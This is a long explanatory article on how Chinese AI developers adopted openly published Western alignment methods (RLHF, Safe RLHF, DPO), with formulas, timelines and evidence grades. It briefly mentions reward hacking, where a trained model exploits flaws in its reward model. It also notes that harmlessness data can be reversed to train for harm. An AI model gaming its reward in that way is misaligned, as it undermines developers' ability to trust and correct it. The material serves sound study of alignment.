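# How Chinese AI developers took up openly published Western alignment research

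## Alignment methods, the developers, and how published research crosses borders

An alignment method is a training technique meant to make an AI model behave as its developers intend, for instance by following instructions and refusing to help with crimes. Western laboratories and universities developed the main methods for language models and described them in openly available papers. Chinese companies, which began releasing their own chatbots in 2023, adopted many of these methods. Their case bears on whether a government or laboratory should give a rival safety knowledge on purpose when so much of it is already public.

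### From predicting text to answering requests

A language model is first pre-trained to predict the next word in an enormous body of text, most of it from the internet. This training does not reward the model for being useful. *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022), the American company OpenAI's announcement of its InstructGPT model, gives this as one reason the older GPT-3 often disappointed its users. When OpenAI asked GPT-3 to explain the moon landing to a six-year-old in a few sentences, the model produced similar requests for explanations of gravity, relativity and the big bang. This was a reasonable guess at how a web page listing such exercises would continue, but it was useless as an answer.

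Post-training is everything a developer does to a model after pre-training. It usually begins with supervised fine-tuning, in which people write good answers to sample requests and the model learns to imitate them. A later stage uses judgments about answers. Its best-known form is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which a second model is built to predict human preferences and the first is trained to produce answers that the second scores highly. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) applied both stages to GPT-3 in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, with the help of 40 contractors who wrote and ranked answers.

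The contractors preferred answers from an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training) to answers from GPT-3, which had 175 billion. When the two models were the same size, they chose InstructGPT 85 percent of the time. On tasks where the answer had to stay within a supplied text, InstructGPT made things up in 21 percent of cases, compared with 41 percent for GPT-3. Tests of social bias showed no significant improvement. OpenAI reported that the additional training took less than 2 percent of the computing power and data used for pre-training.

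A company that already owns a pre-trained model can use alignment training to turn a text predictor into a product people will pay for, at relatively low cost. It has reason to do this even if it has no particular interest in safety. Adopting an alignment method is therefore poor evidence of concern about safety, and it does not guarantee a safer model. OpenAI noted that a model that follows instructions better may be easier to misuse, unless its developer also trains it to refuse. It also worried about an "alignment tax", a loss of performance on other tasks, because developers would be less likely to adopt a method that made their models worse.

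Post-training has expanded considerably since then. The survey *Large Language Model Post-Training* (2026) covers techniques including several kinds of reinforcement learning and distillation, which trains one model on the outputs of another. *Graph Engineering in the Era of LLM Agents* (2026) describes a shift from human preferences towards rewards that a program can check, such as the correct result of a calculation. The Chinese developer Zhipu kept its existing base model for GLM-5.3 and credited the improvement mainly to post-training, according to *Alibaba says next-gen Qwen trained on in-house chips*, a report by the Chinese state media outlet Global Times. Zhipu itself reported a 50 percent gain in coding, but this kind of post-training has little to do with alignment.

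### The developers, and what "Western" covers

Seven Chinese developers recur in the cases. *Beyond DeepSeek* (Meinhardt, Nong and colleagues, 2025) profiled four of them, and *What we learned from 1,604 Chinese AI job postings* (Wu, Denain and Ho, 2026) compared the businesses of several.

- DeepSeek is a Hangzhou startup that grew out of the hedge fund High-Flyer and became famous with its R1 model in January 2025.
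- Alibaba's Qwen team works inside the cloud business of the Alibaba Group; in September 2025 its models overtook those of the American company Meta as the most downloaded family on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models.
- Zhipu, also known as Z.ai, came out of Tsinghua University, makes the GLM models and, as Wu and colleagues report, earned 73.7 percent of its 2025 revenue by running models on its customers' own infrastructure.
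- Moonshot AI, a startup with money from Alibaba and Tencent, makes the Kimi models, one of which Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat* ranked as the leading Chinese model in late 2026.
- MiniMax gets about 70 percent of its revenue from consumer products such as the companion app Talkie.
- Tencent, the owner of WeChat, makes the Hunyuan (now Hy) models and invests in its competitors, most recently in a DeepSeek funding round of at least $12 billion, which Peng (2026), in *DeepSeek Raises $12B+, Manus Lands $500M After Its Meta Split*, summarized from press reports.
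- Shanghai AI Laboratory is a state-backed research institute, not a company, and releases the InternLM models.

"Western" here describes institutions rather than people, namely American companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, and universities in North America and Europe. Many researchers who publish from these institutions trained in China. Zhao, Gu and colleagues (2022), in *One Venue, Two Conferences*, point out that some laboratories in the United States consist largely or entirely of Chinese international students, and that graduates who go home may take their connections with them. Knowledge that researchers carry with them is harder to trace than knowledge passed on through cited papers.

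Zhao and colleagues found that American and Chinese papers at NeurIPS, one of the main machine learning conferences, cite each other less than their numbers would predict. American papers made up 60 percent of the sample but only 34 percent of the citations in Chinese papers; Chinese papers made up 34 percent of the sample but only 9 percent of the citations in American ones. However, the sample ends in 2021, before the period that matters here. It also leaves out large corporate laboratories, including Alibaba and Tencent, because the data did not show which country their authors worked in, and another 43 percent of all papers, because their author records were missing. By contrast, *AI Patents in the United States and China* (2026) finds that Chinese AI patents have much stronger citation ties to American AI patents than other Chinese patents do. Neither citation count can show whether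 a particular company took a particular method from a particular paper; that requires the company's own documents.

### What laboratories publish

Open publication comes in five forms, and each hands over something different.

A paper explains how to carry out a method. Ouyang and colleagues, for example, gave the order of the steps, the size of each dataset and how they screened their contractors. A dataset contains the human judgments themselves, which a competitor would otherwise have to pay people to make. Anthropic released about 160,000 comparisons between pairs of answers, according to *Decoding Alignment* (Chalkidis, 2025), a survey of the documents that developers publish about their models. Code provides a working version of the method, including the small settings that authors tend to leave out of a paper.

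Open weights are model parameters that anyone can download, run and retrain. They let a developer start from a finished model, and Meinhardt and colleagues write that many Chinese laboratories at first built on Meta's open-weight Llama. The weights do not show how a model was trained, and few developers also release the training data and the full code. *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (2026) documents that American developers and scientists now also use Chinese models.

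Policy documents are the last form of published alignment work. Some, such as the "constitution" that Anthropic wrote for its model Claude, list principles for a model's behaviour. Others are safety frameworks, in which a developer sets out which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it does when they appear. Other developers can adopt a safety framework's categories, thresholds and wording, though they won't learn a training technique from it.

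### Four grades of evidence

Uptake means that a developer uses a published idea, as its own reports, data, code or policy text show. The evidence for it varies a great deal in strength. From strong to weak:

1. Stated use: the developer writes that it used the method and cites the source. Alibaba's report on Qwen2, as Chalkidis quotes it, names direct preference optimization (DPO), a method from Stanford University, and cites the paper.
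2. Reuse: the developer works with the published data or code. Meta did this when it trained the first scoring models for Llama 2 on public comparisons from Anthropic, OpenAI and Stanford, while it was still collecting its own.
3. Resemblance: the developer's text closely matches an earlier one but does not credit it. The Qwen2 report says that post-training makes the model "helpful, honest, and harmless", a formula that researchers at Anthropic had proposed in 2021.
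4. Bare citation: the work appears among the references and nothing more. Ouyang and colleagues cite studies of human feedback in translation and story generation, yet they took their own procedure from two earlier papers on summarizing and on style.

Stated use ranks above reuse because it identifies both the method and its source. A company has little reason to credit a competitor falsely, but it may use a borrowed dataset only to test a model it trained another way. Even stated use doesn't show whether the developer would have found the method by itself a year later.

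Resemblance is the grade of evidence that is easiest to overread. Two texts may agree because one author copied the other, because both drew on a third text, or because both faced the same problem and it has few sensible solutions. The exact wording of "helpful, honest, and harmless" makes borrowing very likely, but Alibaba could have picked it up from several places. OpenAI had repeated the phrase in the InstructGPT paper, and Chalkidis found the same three aims in almost every model family he examined. Where only the ideas match, a company could plausibly have reached them independently. Any company that offers a chatbot to the public will soon notice that some answers are useless, some false and some dangerous, and it may well draw up a similar list of aims without reading anyone else's.

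Zhao and colleagues mention that observers had noted many similarities between ethics statements from Chinese AI institutions and those from elsewhere, although the two research communities had little contact on the subject and nobody based in Asia helped write the draft NeurIPS code of ethics. These similarities do not show whether either community borrowed from the other, because researchers can read published work without contacting the people who wrote it. A resemblance is stronger evidence of borrowing when the shared detail is arbitrary, such as an odd threshold or a repeated mistake. Similar behaviour is weaker evidence than similar text, because a model can pick up another model's way of refusing through distillation, even if its developer never read the relevant paper.

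### Dates, 2022 to 2026

The dates of Chinese model releases up to 2025 come from Meinhardt and colleagues. Those for 2026 come from Liu's *Chinese firms including DeepSeek, MiniMax unveil new AI achievements* (2026) and *综述丨模型迭代注重效能 应用治理同步推进* (2026), the November review by Xinhua, the Chinese state news agency.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| January to March 2022 | OpenAI makes InstructGPT the default on its paid service and publishes the method |
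| April 2022 | Anthropic publishes its own work on human feedback, with data |
| October and November 2022 | The United States restricts exports of advanced chips to China; OpenAI launches ChatGPT |
| December 2022 | Anthropic publishes constitutional AI, in which a model judges answers against written principles |
| April 2023 | Alibaba releases Tongyi Qianwen, the first Qwen model |
| May 2023 | Stanford researchers publish DPO, which learns from preferences without a separate scoring model |
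| February 2024 | DeepSeek publishes GRPO, a reinforcement learning method of its own |
| May 2024 | AI companies make the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at the Seoul summit |
| June 2024 | Alibaba releases Qwen2 |
| December 2024 | Seventeen companies sign the Chinese AI Safety Commitments; DeepSeek releases V3 |
| January 2025 | DeepSeek releases R1 |
| July 2025 | Moonshot releases Kimi K2 and Zhipu releases GLM-4.5 |
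| July 2026 | DeepSeek opens its V4-Flash model to outside developers in a public test |
| November 2026 | Alibaba releases Qwen4-Max and Zhipu releases GLM-5.4 |

*Graph Engineering in the Era of LLM Agents* presents the technical part of this history as one sequence from InstructGPT through constitutional AI and DPO to GRPO and R1. By 2024, a Chinese developer was adding to these methods as well as adopting them.

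### How much developers disclose

The two strongest grades of evidence depend on what developers choose to write down, and developers write down less than they used to. Chalkidis looked for answers to ten questions in the published documents of six model families: OpenAI's GPT, Anthropic's Claude, Google's Gemini and Gemma, Meta's Llama and Alibaba's Qwen. The questions included which aims the developer trained for, who chose them, who the annotators were, how the developer used their judgments and whether it released the data. He graded the answers from 0 (no information) to 4 (complete by the standards of open science).

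Only the early versions of GPT, Claude and Llama, from 2022 and 2023, earned high grades. Later reports focus mostly on test scores and new capabilities. Of the six families, only Claude came with published preference data, which are pairs of answers labeled to show which is better. Chalkidis suspects commercial secrecy, but adds that developers may have had nothing new to say about human feedback, or may have replaced much of it with ratings generated by models.

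For Qwen, he found a reasonably good account of how Alibaba selected prompts and used preference data, but nothing on who chose the aims, how annotators should weigh competing aims, or who the annotators were. He found answers to even fewer of the ten questions in Google's Gemma reports, although Gemma relies on the documents for Gemini. On this evidence, Chinese and Western developers seem similarly reticent about alignment training.

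The evidence is thin, though. Qwen is the only Chinese family in the survey, which leaves out DeepSeek and Kimi. Chalkidis also excludes the first Qwen generation on the mistaken ground that Alibaba did not align it with human feedback. Alibaba trained a reward model (the scoring model in RLHF) on annotators' comparisons and used it to tune its chat models in 2023. If a careful reader of these documents can miss a whole training stage, a method's absence from a report is weak evidence that the developer did not use it.

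Meinhardt and colleagues fill part of the gap for 2025. DeepSeek followed its first report on R1 with a peer-reviewed version that includes 12 pages on safety, and Moonshot's Kimi K2 report has a section on safety tests. These sections mostly cover how the finished models behave rather than how the developers trained them. Alibaba disclosed even less about its top model of late 2026. According to OhmyNews' *AI에이전트, 딥시크·텐센트·알리바바의 세 가지 답안지*, a Korean comparison of three Chinese releases, the company launched the preview of Qwen4-Max without publishing its size, benchmark scores or any plan to open the weights.

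## Reinforcement learning from human feedback in Chinese chat models

Between September 2023 and April 2024, four Chinese developers published accounts of how they had trained chat models with RLHF, and all four cited OpenAI's InstructGPT paper. The accounts show which parts of the method the developers copied and which they had to work out for themselves.

### How RLHF works

In the procedure that Ouyang and colleagues described, contractors first wrote answers to about 13,000 prompts, and GPT-3 learned to imitate them. Because judging an answer is usually quicker than writing a good one, contractors then ranked answers from OpenAI's models instead of writing their own. For each of 33,000 prompts, a contractor ranked between four and nine answers. Ranking nine answers produces 36 pairwise comparisons, so preference data accumulate quickly. The data are also noisy, since two contractors agreed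 on the better answer only about 73 percent of the time.

The reward model is a language model refitted to put out a single number, the reward *r*, for a prompt and an answer. OpenAI assumed that the probability of a person preferring answer A to answer B depends only on the difference between their rewards:

$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

The Bradley–Terry model, a 1952 formula for paired comparisons, converts the difference between two answers' scores into the probability that a person prefers the first. If A scores 2 and B scores 1, the probability that the person prefers A is 0.73. Equal scores give 0.5, and a lead of 3 gives 0.95. Training adjusts the reward model so that the answers people chose receive high probabilities. It does this by reducing the loss, which for each pair is the negative logarithm of the probability assigned to the chosen answer.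 In the first example, the loss is 0.31 if the person chose A and 1.31 if the person chose B.

Scores of 102 and 101 would also give 0.73. A reward is meaningful only in comparison with the reward for another answer to the same prompt, which later caused problems for Zhipu.

In the last stage the language model writes answers to new prompts, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely. OpenAI and all four Chinese developers used proximal policy optimization (PPO), which limits how far a single update can move the model. But the reward model only approximates human judgment, and a language model that trains against it for long enough will find answers that it overrates. Researchers call this reward hacking. To limit it, OpenAI subtracted a penalty for drifting away from the starting model:

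$$\text{maximize} \quad E\left[\, r(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_0(y \mid x)} \,\right]$$

Here π(y|x) is the probability that the model being trained gives answer *y* to prompt *x*, π₀(y|x) is the same probability for the starting model, *E* is the average over prompts and answers, and β sets the strength of the penalty. Suppose an answer gets a reward of 2, but the model is now 100 times as likely to write it as the starting model was. The natural logarithm of 100 is 4.6, so with β at 0.2 the penalty is 0.92. That leaves a net reward of 1.08, hardly more than for an answer with a reward of 1 that the model writes as often as before. With β at 0.04 the penalty is only 0.18. Baichuan began its training at 0.2 and Alibaba used 0.04, though the numbers are not strictly comparable because the companies' rewards may have different scales.

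RLHF had made GPT-3 worse at some standard tests, including reading comprehension and translation from French, so OpenAI added another term to the training objective for ordinary next-word prediction on pre-training text. This variant, which it called PPO-ptx, greatly reduced these declines without making contractors like the answers less.

PPO is awkward to run. *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part I* (2023) explains that it needs four models at once: the model being trained, a fixed copy of the starting model, the reward model, and a value model that estimates future reward. The results are sensitive to the settings, and the quality of the reward model limits the quality of the finished model.

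### What OpenAI and Anthropic made public

Ouyang and colleagues published the formulas, the size of each dataset, many of the training settings and their instructions to contractors, but OpenAI did not release the rankings.

The InstructGPT paper also gave more guidance on following instructions than on refusing them. When a user's request was potentially harmful, OpenAI put helpfulness first during training, because the alternative required difficult design decisions that it left to later work. It put truthfulness and harmlessness first only when it evaluated the finished models. More than 96 percent of the paper's data was in English.

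A month later, Anthropic published much of what had been missing on harmlessness. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) described models of up to 52 billion parameters trained to be both helpful and harmless. Crowdworkers chatted with a model and saw two replies at each turn. Some asked for help and picked the better reply, while others tried to provoke harmful replies, such as a plan for a bank robbery, and picked the more harmful one. This produced about 118,000 comparisons for helpfulness and 44,000 for harmlessness.

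A reward model trained mainly on either helpfulness or harmlessness did much worse than chance on the other, while one trained on a mix of data learned both. Language models trained only to be helpful were easier to use for harmful purposes. RLHF made small models somewhat worse on standard tests but improved larger ones when they had to answer without worked examples, which made the method more commercially attractive to developers thinking of copying it.

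Two practical details mattered for later users. The first was preference-model pretraining, which Anthropic had introduced in 2021. In this method, the reward model trains on a large set of comparisons made from websites such as Stack Exchange and Reddit before it trains on more expensive human judgments. The second was a mistake in how the data was collected. The crowdworkers who attacked the model always continued from the more harmful reply, so their conversations got steadily worse and the data contained few examples of good responses to bad requests. Anthropic advised others to continue from the better reply instead.

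Anthropic put the helpfulness data on GitHub with the paper and promised to release the rest later. It argued that alignment data should be a public good. It granted that language models could do harm, but said it seemed that "no such argument can be made for alignment data", and that companies that treated such data as a commercial advantage might make AI as a whole less safe. This argument is weakened by the fact that data marking the more harmful of two replies can be used to train a model to be either harmless or harmful. Bai and colleagues at Anthropic themselves concede that anyone who can train for harmlessness can reverse the sign and train for harm, and that RLHF could serve censorship, fraud and misinformation. Researchers did something similar by accident in 2019, when a bug made a version of GPT-2 optimize for negative sentiment.

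### Four Chinese versions

*Qwen Technical Report* (Bai, Bai and colleagues, 2023) described Alibaba's first Qwen models. In the same month, the startup Baichuan published *Baichuan 2* (2023), which described two chat models with 7 and 13 billion parameters. Shanghai AI Laboratory followed with *InternLM2 Technical Report* (2024). A month later, *ChatGLM-RLHF* (Hou, Niu and colleagues, 2024) described the system that Zhipu and Tsinghua University had built for Zhipu's chatbot.

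| Account | Published | Months after the InstructGPT paper | Main addition to the InstructGPT procedure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bai and colleagues (Alibaba) | September 2023 | 18 | Preference-model pretraining, from Anthropic |
| *Baichuan 2* | September 2023 | 18 | A large campaign of attacks on the model to gather safety data |
| *InternLM2 Technical Report* | March 2024 | 24 | A reward model that weighs preferences by condition |
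| Hou and colleagues (Zhipu) | April 2024 | 25 | Rewards measured against a reference answer |

These intervals probably overstate how long uptake took. A company has no use for RLHF until it has a pre-trained model worth aligning, and Alibaba released its first Qwen model only in April 2023. The larger ChatGLM model in Zhipu's experiments has the version number 2310, which suggests that it dates from October 2023. The commercial case for RLHF also became much clearer when OpenAI launched ChatGPT in November 2022, and Alibaba and Baichuan published ten months later.

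Alibaba drew on research from two American laboratories, OpenAI and Anthropic. Bai and colleagues write that their RLHF follows the InstructGPT paper and a 2017 study of human feedback, and they cite Anthropic for preference-model pretraining. To counter the alignment tax, they adopted OpenAI's method of mixing pre-training text into PPO. They found that this takes much more pre-training text than PPO data, but that giving the text too much weight in the training objective keeps the model from learning to produce responses the reward model scores highly.

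Alibaba's own contribution was mostly its choice of data. It sorted prompts with about 6,600 tags to keep them varied and complex, and it collected answers from Qwen models of several sizes. During PPO, it had the model write two answers to each prompt, which worked better in its internal tests. Three annotators then ranked answers to 300 instructions in Chinese. The RLHF version of the 14-billion-parameter model did clearly better than the version with supervised fine-tuning alone, but not as well as GPT-4. Alibaba names helpfulness, informativeness and validity as criteria, but not safety, although it had included examples about violence, bias and pornography in the supervised stage.

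Baichuan trained its reward model with the same loss function as InstructGPT. It also states that annotators labeled prompts according to principles "similar to Claude". Credit for values rather than for a technique is uncommon in these reports, but the wording does not make clear whether Baichuan worked from Anthropic's text or only noticed a similarity. The reward model chose correctly 81.5 percent of the time when annotators considered one answer significantly better. When they were unsure, its accuracy was 54.5 percent, only slightly better than chance.

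Baichuan's account covers safety in much more depth than Alibaba's. Ten specialists with internet security experience prepared about 1,000 initial examples, then directed 50 outsourced annotators who attacked the model and produced 200,000 prompts. Baichuan used PPO with a reward model that combined helpfulness and harmlessness, and used DPO, a simpler way to learn from preferences, to address specific weaknesses. It compared the model before and after this work and found it much less harmful and about as helpful. This is evidence that the model became safer, which Alibaba's test could not provide, but Baichuan ran the comparison itself, and the result reflects the whole safety effort rather than RLHF alone.

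**Shanghai AI Laboratory** called its version COOL RLHF, short for conditional online RLHF. The laboratory cites the same two papers as Alibaba for the basic method and tries to correct two of its weaknesses. The first is that people's preferences can conflict. For example, the safest reply to a question about poisons may be the least useful. The laboratory's reward model therefore takes a condition as part of its input, which determines how it weighs different preferences. The second weakness is reward hacking, which the laboratory tried to counter by repeating RLHF over several rounds so that the model could adapt to new human feedback.

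Anthropic had published a similar loop in 2022, in which it updated its models on new comparisons about once a week for five weeks. The similarity does not prove borrowing, because any team that runs PPO for long enough will notice that its reward model no longer judges the language model's outputs reliably, and collecting new comparisons is the obvious remedy.

Zhipu gave the fullest account of what went wrong. Hou and colleagues collected 221,866 comparisons, more than Anthropic had. For each comparison, annotators made one choice based on both helpfulness and safety. The safety criterion covered content that might provoke controversy, a description broad enough to include much of what Chinese content rules restrict.

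Annotators tended to like long answers, so the reward model was liable to favour length over substance. Zhipu grouped the pairs of answers by difference in length and balanced each group so that the longer answer won about as often as it lost. Rewards also varied widely between kinds of task, as expected when scores are meaningful only for comparing answers to the same prompt. To correct for this, Zhipu generated a reference answer to every prompt in advance and rewarded the model according to how much its answer outscored the reference.

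RLHF also made the model lose some of what it had learned. Zhipu had taught it to introduce itself as ChatGLM, but after RLHF it called itself "an AI assistant". It also began to produce faulty JSON, a data format that other programs read. To preserve these abilities, the researchers added next-word prediction on a small set of human-written answers to the training. They remark that earlier studies had paid the problem little attention. OpenAI had, however, used a similar remedy for a similar loss, mixing pre-training text into its RLHF training.

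Human annotators compared the 32-billion-parameter ChatGLM model before and after RLHF on 400 Chinese instructions. They preferred the RLHF version in 30 percent of cases and the earlier one in 15 percent, with 55 percent ties. The gain was largest in creative writing, at 40 percent to 8, and negligible in mathematics, at 16 to 14. On AlignBench, a Chinese test that GPT-4 marks out of 10, the average score rose from 6.37 to 6.75. Length may explain part of this increase, because answers grew from about 306 to 380 tokens (words or pieces of words) and the researchers acknowledge that GPT-4 tends to give longer answers higher marks. They also claim that RLHF made ChatGLM safer, but neither test has a category for safety.

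All four developers stated that they used the published method, which is the strongest grade of evidence. They still had to do the engineering themselves. Zhipu reports that PPO on its larger model took at least 8 or 16 servers, each with eight Nvidia A100 chips, for two to three days, and that generating answers took more than 80 percent of the time. Secrecy at OpenAI might not have delayed them for long, because PPO, the 2017 study of human feedback and OpenAI's work on summarization were already public. The InstructGPT paper added a worked example on a general-purpose assistant, but ChatGPT's success would have given competitors a reason to look for one.

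### Anthropic's dataset in China

Anthropic's data had less visible influence than its methods. Alibaba used Anthropic's comparisons to test its reward model. After preference-model pretraining, the model correctly predicted the choices of Anthropic's American crowdworkers 76.5 percent of the time on the main helpfulness set. Further training on Alibaba's own comparisons lowered this to 74.0 percent and raised accuracy on Alibaba's corresponding set from 62.7 to 74.8 percent. Bai and colleagues at Alibaba take the pretrained model's scores as a sign that it generalizes well to unfamiliar data, which implies that they did not train it on Anthropic's comparisons, but they do not identify the pretraining data.

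Baichuan found that answers from open datasets and from other companies' models did not improve its reward model, and it trained the reward model only on answers from its own models. This suggests that preference data transfer less well than methods do. A reward model has to score answers from its developer's own language model, and these differ from the answers other companies' models produce. But the evidence comes from one company, which does not name the datasets it tried, so it is not conclusive.

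Chinese translations of Anthropic's dataset also exist. They are most useful to university groups and small companies, which cannot easily pay for 200,000 judgments as Zhipu did. Their existence is not evidence that any of the four developers trained on them. The translations also preserve the judgments of a small group of people. Anthropic recruited mainly in the United States, and at one stage roughly 20 crowdworkers had supplied about 80 percent of the data. In a retrospective check, crowdworkers and Anthropic's researchers agreed on only about 63 percent of choices. Chinese annotators might well have chosen differently, particularly on political subjects.

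### Safe RLHF

Researchers at Peking University took up the conflict between helpfulness and harmlessness directly. In *Safe RLHF* (2023), Dai, Pan and colleagues split the reward in two. Annotators decide separately which answer is more helpful and which is more harmful. The first set of judgments trains an ordinary reward model, and the second trains a cost model, whose score *c* rises with the harmfulness of the answer. As *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) sets out the problem, the language model should then

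$$\text{maximize} \quad E[r(x,y)] \quad \text{subject to} \quad E[c(x,y)] \le d$$

where *d* is the average harmfulness that the developer will accept. PPO cannot handle such a limit directly, so the method folds it into a single score, r − λ(c − d). The weight λ changes during training: it rises while the average cost is above the limit and falls when the cost is below it.

Suppose *d* is 0. Answer A has a reward of 2 and a cost of 1. Answer B is duller but harmless, with a reward of 1 and a cost of −1. If λ is 0.2, A scores 1.8 and B scores 1.2, so training favours A. If too many answers like A push the average cost over the limit, λ goes up. At λ = 1, A scores 1 and B scores 2, so training favours B. The developer chooses the limit and the algorithm balances reward against cost, whereas Zhipu's annotators had to balance the two themselves in every comparison.

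Safe RLHF clearly derives from InstructGPT. It keeps the penalty for drifting from the starting model, and its "PTX loss" shares an arbitrary abbreviation with OpenAI's PPO-ptx, which is unlikely to be a coincidence.

The evidence that the method works is modest. *BeaverTails* (2023), which presents a dataset of human preferences about safety, reports using it to train Alpaca-7B, a Stanford model built on Meta's LLaMA. After the training, answers to hostile prompts had lower cost scores. But a cost model did the scoring, so the result shows that the training lowered the scores it was meant to lower, not whether people would find the answers safer.

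*Provably Convergent Primal-Dual DPO for Constrained LLM Alignment* (2025) points out that the method requires a developer to train three models (reward, cost and language model), which takes a lot of memory and computing power. The method also limits only the average cost of the answers. Ninety-nine answers with a cost of −0.1 and one with a cost of 9 satisfy a limit of 0, although the single bad answer may be the one that matters. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) lists later methods that tighten this condition, including one that requires the limit to hold with high statistical confidence. It proposes leaving the trained model unchanged and applying the trade-off between reward and cost while the model is writing.

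Hou and colleagues at Zhipu cite Safe RLHF among earlier work on RLHF, but they used a single reward model instead. Safe RLHF is a refinement aimed specifically at harm, and it came from a university in the same city as Zhipu. The part of RLHF that ChatGLM adopted, which improved the product, came from California.

### Human feedback after 2024

Developers can remove human annotators from RLHF without changing the reinforcement learning algorithm. *Pre-Trained Policy Discriminators are General Reward Models* (2025) describes PPO experiments on several models, including Alibaba's Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, with an RLHF dataset built without human annotators. The InstructGPT paper also used PPO, but here the algorithm's connection to human judgment is indirect, although a developer using such a system in 2026 could still call it RLHF.

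The 2026 announcements from Alibaba and Zhipu do not make clear what role human feedback now plays in training their models. The gain Zhipu reported for GLM-5.3 was in coding, where a program can check the answer and human preferences are less necessary, and Alibaba disclosed very little about Qwen4-Max. The two companies' accounts from 2023 and 2024 are good evidence of how they trained their models then, but they do not show that people still compare answers for the current ones.

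## Direct preference optimization at DeepSeek and Alibaba

PPO was the most demanding part of the procedure that Chinese developers copied from InstructGPT. In May 2023, before any of the four accounts of Chinese RLHF had appeared, Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) at Stanford University published *Direct Preference Optimization* (DPO), a way to learn from the same preference data without PPO or a separate reward model. They started from the RLHF objective and derived a much simpler loss with the same optimum. DeepSeek and Alibaba both adopted DPO, and Alibaba's reports are detailed enough to show why it wanted the method.

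### How the reward model drops out

RLHF looks for the model π that earns the highest average reward after subtracting the penalty for drifting from the starting model π₀. PPO approaches that model by trial and error. But the objective also has an exact solution, which earlier research had already worked out:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, \pi_0(y \mid x)\, e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}$$

The best model multiplies the starting model's probability for each answer by a factor that grows with the reward. Dividing by Z(x), the sum of these products over all possible answers to the prompt, makes the probabilities add up to 1.

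Suppose a prompt has only two possible answers, A and B. The starting model gives them probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, their rewards are 0 and 1, and β is 1. Multiplying each probability by exp(reward/β) leaves A at 0.6 and raises B to 0.4 × 2.72, or 1.09. Dividing both by their sum gives new probabilities of 0.36 for A and 0.64 for B. With a weaker penalty (β = 0.5), B's probability would be 0.83.

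Real prompts have far too many possible answers for this calculation. Alibaba's Qwen2 has a vocabulary of 151,643 tokens, which allows about 3.5 quadrillion answers of three tokens alone. Rafailov and colleagues therefore used the formula in reverse. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives the reward in terms of the best model:

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_0(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

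Z(x) is still there, but it depends only on the prompt. The Bradley–Terry model uses only the difference between the rewards for two answers to the same prompt, so the Z(x) terms cancel. What remains is the probability that a person prefers one answer to the other, expressed entirely through probabilities that the two language models can compute. A developer can then fit the language model itself to the preference data, in the same way that it would have fitted a reward model. If *y_w* is the preferred answer and *y_l* the rejected one, the loss for a pair is

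$$L = -\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_0(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_0(y_l \mid x)}\right), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

At the start of training, π and π₀ are identical, so both logarithms are 0. The implied probability that a person prefers either answer is 0.5, and the loss is 0.69. Suppose that after some training the log-ratio is +2 for the preferred answer and −1 for the rejected one. The model is then about 7.4 times as likely as the starting model to write the preferred answer, and about 0.37 times as likely to write the rejected one. With β at 0.1, the margin is 0.1 × (2 − (−1)) = 0.3. The implied probability that a person prefers the first answer rises to 0.57, and the loss falls to 0.55.

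Each update raises the probability of the preferred answer and lowers that of the rejected one. The worse the model currently ranks the pair, the larger the update. In the example, the weight on the update is 0.43. Swapping the two log-ratios would raise it to 0.57, and a margin of 3 would lower it to 0.05. Training therefore concentrates on pairs that the model still gets wrong. Rafailov and colleagues found that the model could degenerate without this weighting.

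They also proved that, under mild assumptions, this form can represent any reward function that fits the Bradley–Terry model, except for a constant added to the reward of every answer to a given prompt. Adding this constant changes neither the preferences nor the best model. In theory, DPO can therefore learn everything RLHF can learn from the same comparisons.

### What DPO saves and what it gives up

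PPO uses four models during training. DPO needs only two, the model being trained and the starting model, and a developer can keep the starting model out of memory by computing its probabilities in advance. The *Yi-Lightning Technical Report* (2024) describes how the Chinese startup 01.AI did this, storing the probabilities for every pair of answers before each round of training. DPO also learns from existing answers, whereas PPO generates new ones during training, which took up most of Zhipu's PPO training time.

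*Large Language Models* (2026), an introduction for engineers, puts the computation needed for the older method at 4.9 petaflop/s-days for supervised fine-tuning and 60 for PPO. (One petaflop/s-day is a day's work for a machine that performs a million billion operations per second.) DPO has more in common with supervised fine-tuning, although it has to process two answers to each prompt. Its lower computing needs were an obvious attraction for a company with few advanced chips and, after October 2022, an uncertain supply of them. However, Alibaba does not give chip shortages as a reason for using DPO in its reports, and needing less computation would appeal to developers anywhere.

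DPO saves less directly on labels, because it needs data on which answers are better, just as RLHF does. Rafailov and colleagues expected developers to reuse public preference datasets. To address the resulting mismatch between the dataset and the starting model, they suggested first training the model to imitate the dataset's preferred answers. Chinese developers saved more by using programs and other language models to judge answers, which would have reduced the cost of RLHF too.

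A serious limitation of basic DPO is that its preference pairs stay the same while the model changes. A reward model can score new answers during training, but a fixed set of pairs contains no judgment of new mistakes that appear in them. The French developer Mistral, in *Ministral 3* (2026), therefore used an online version, in which the current model writes two answers and a reward model ranks them. Mistral reports that this matched human preferences significantly better than the offline version and was particularly useful against answers that never end. But the online version requires a reward model and the generation of new answers, both of which basic DPO avoids.

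Another weakness is that the loss depends only on the gap between the two log-ratios. It can therefore fall even as the model becomes less likely to write the better answer, provided the worse answer's log-ratio falls further. Log-ratios of −1 for the better answer and −4 for the worse give the same margin of 0.3 as +2 and −1, and so the same loss of 0.55, although in the first case the better answer has become less likely.

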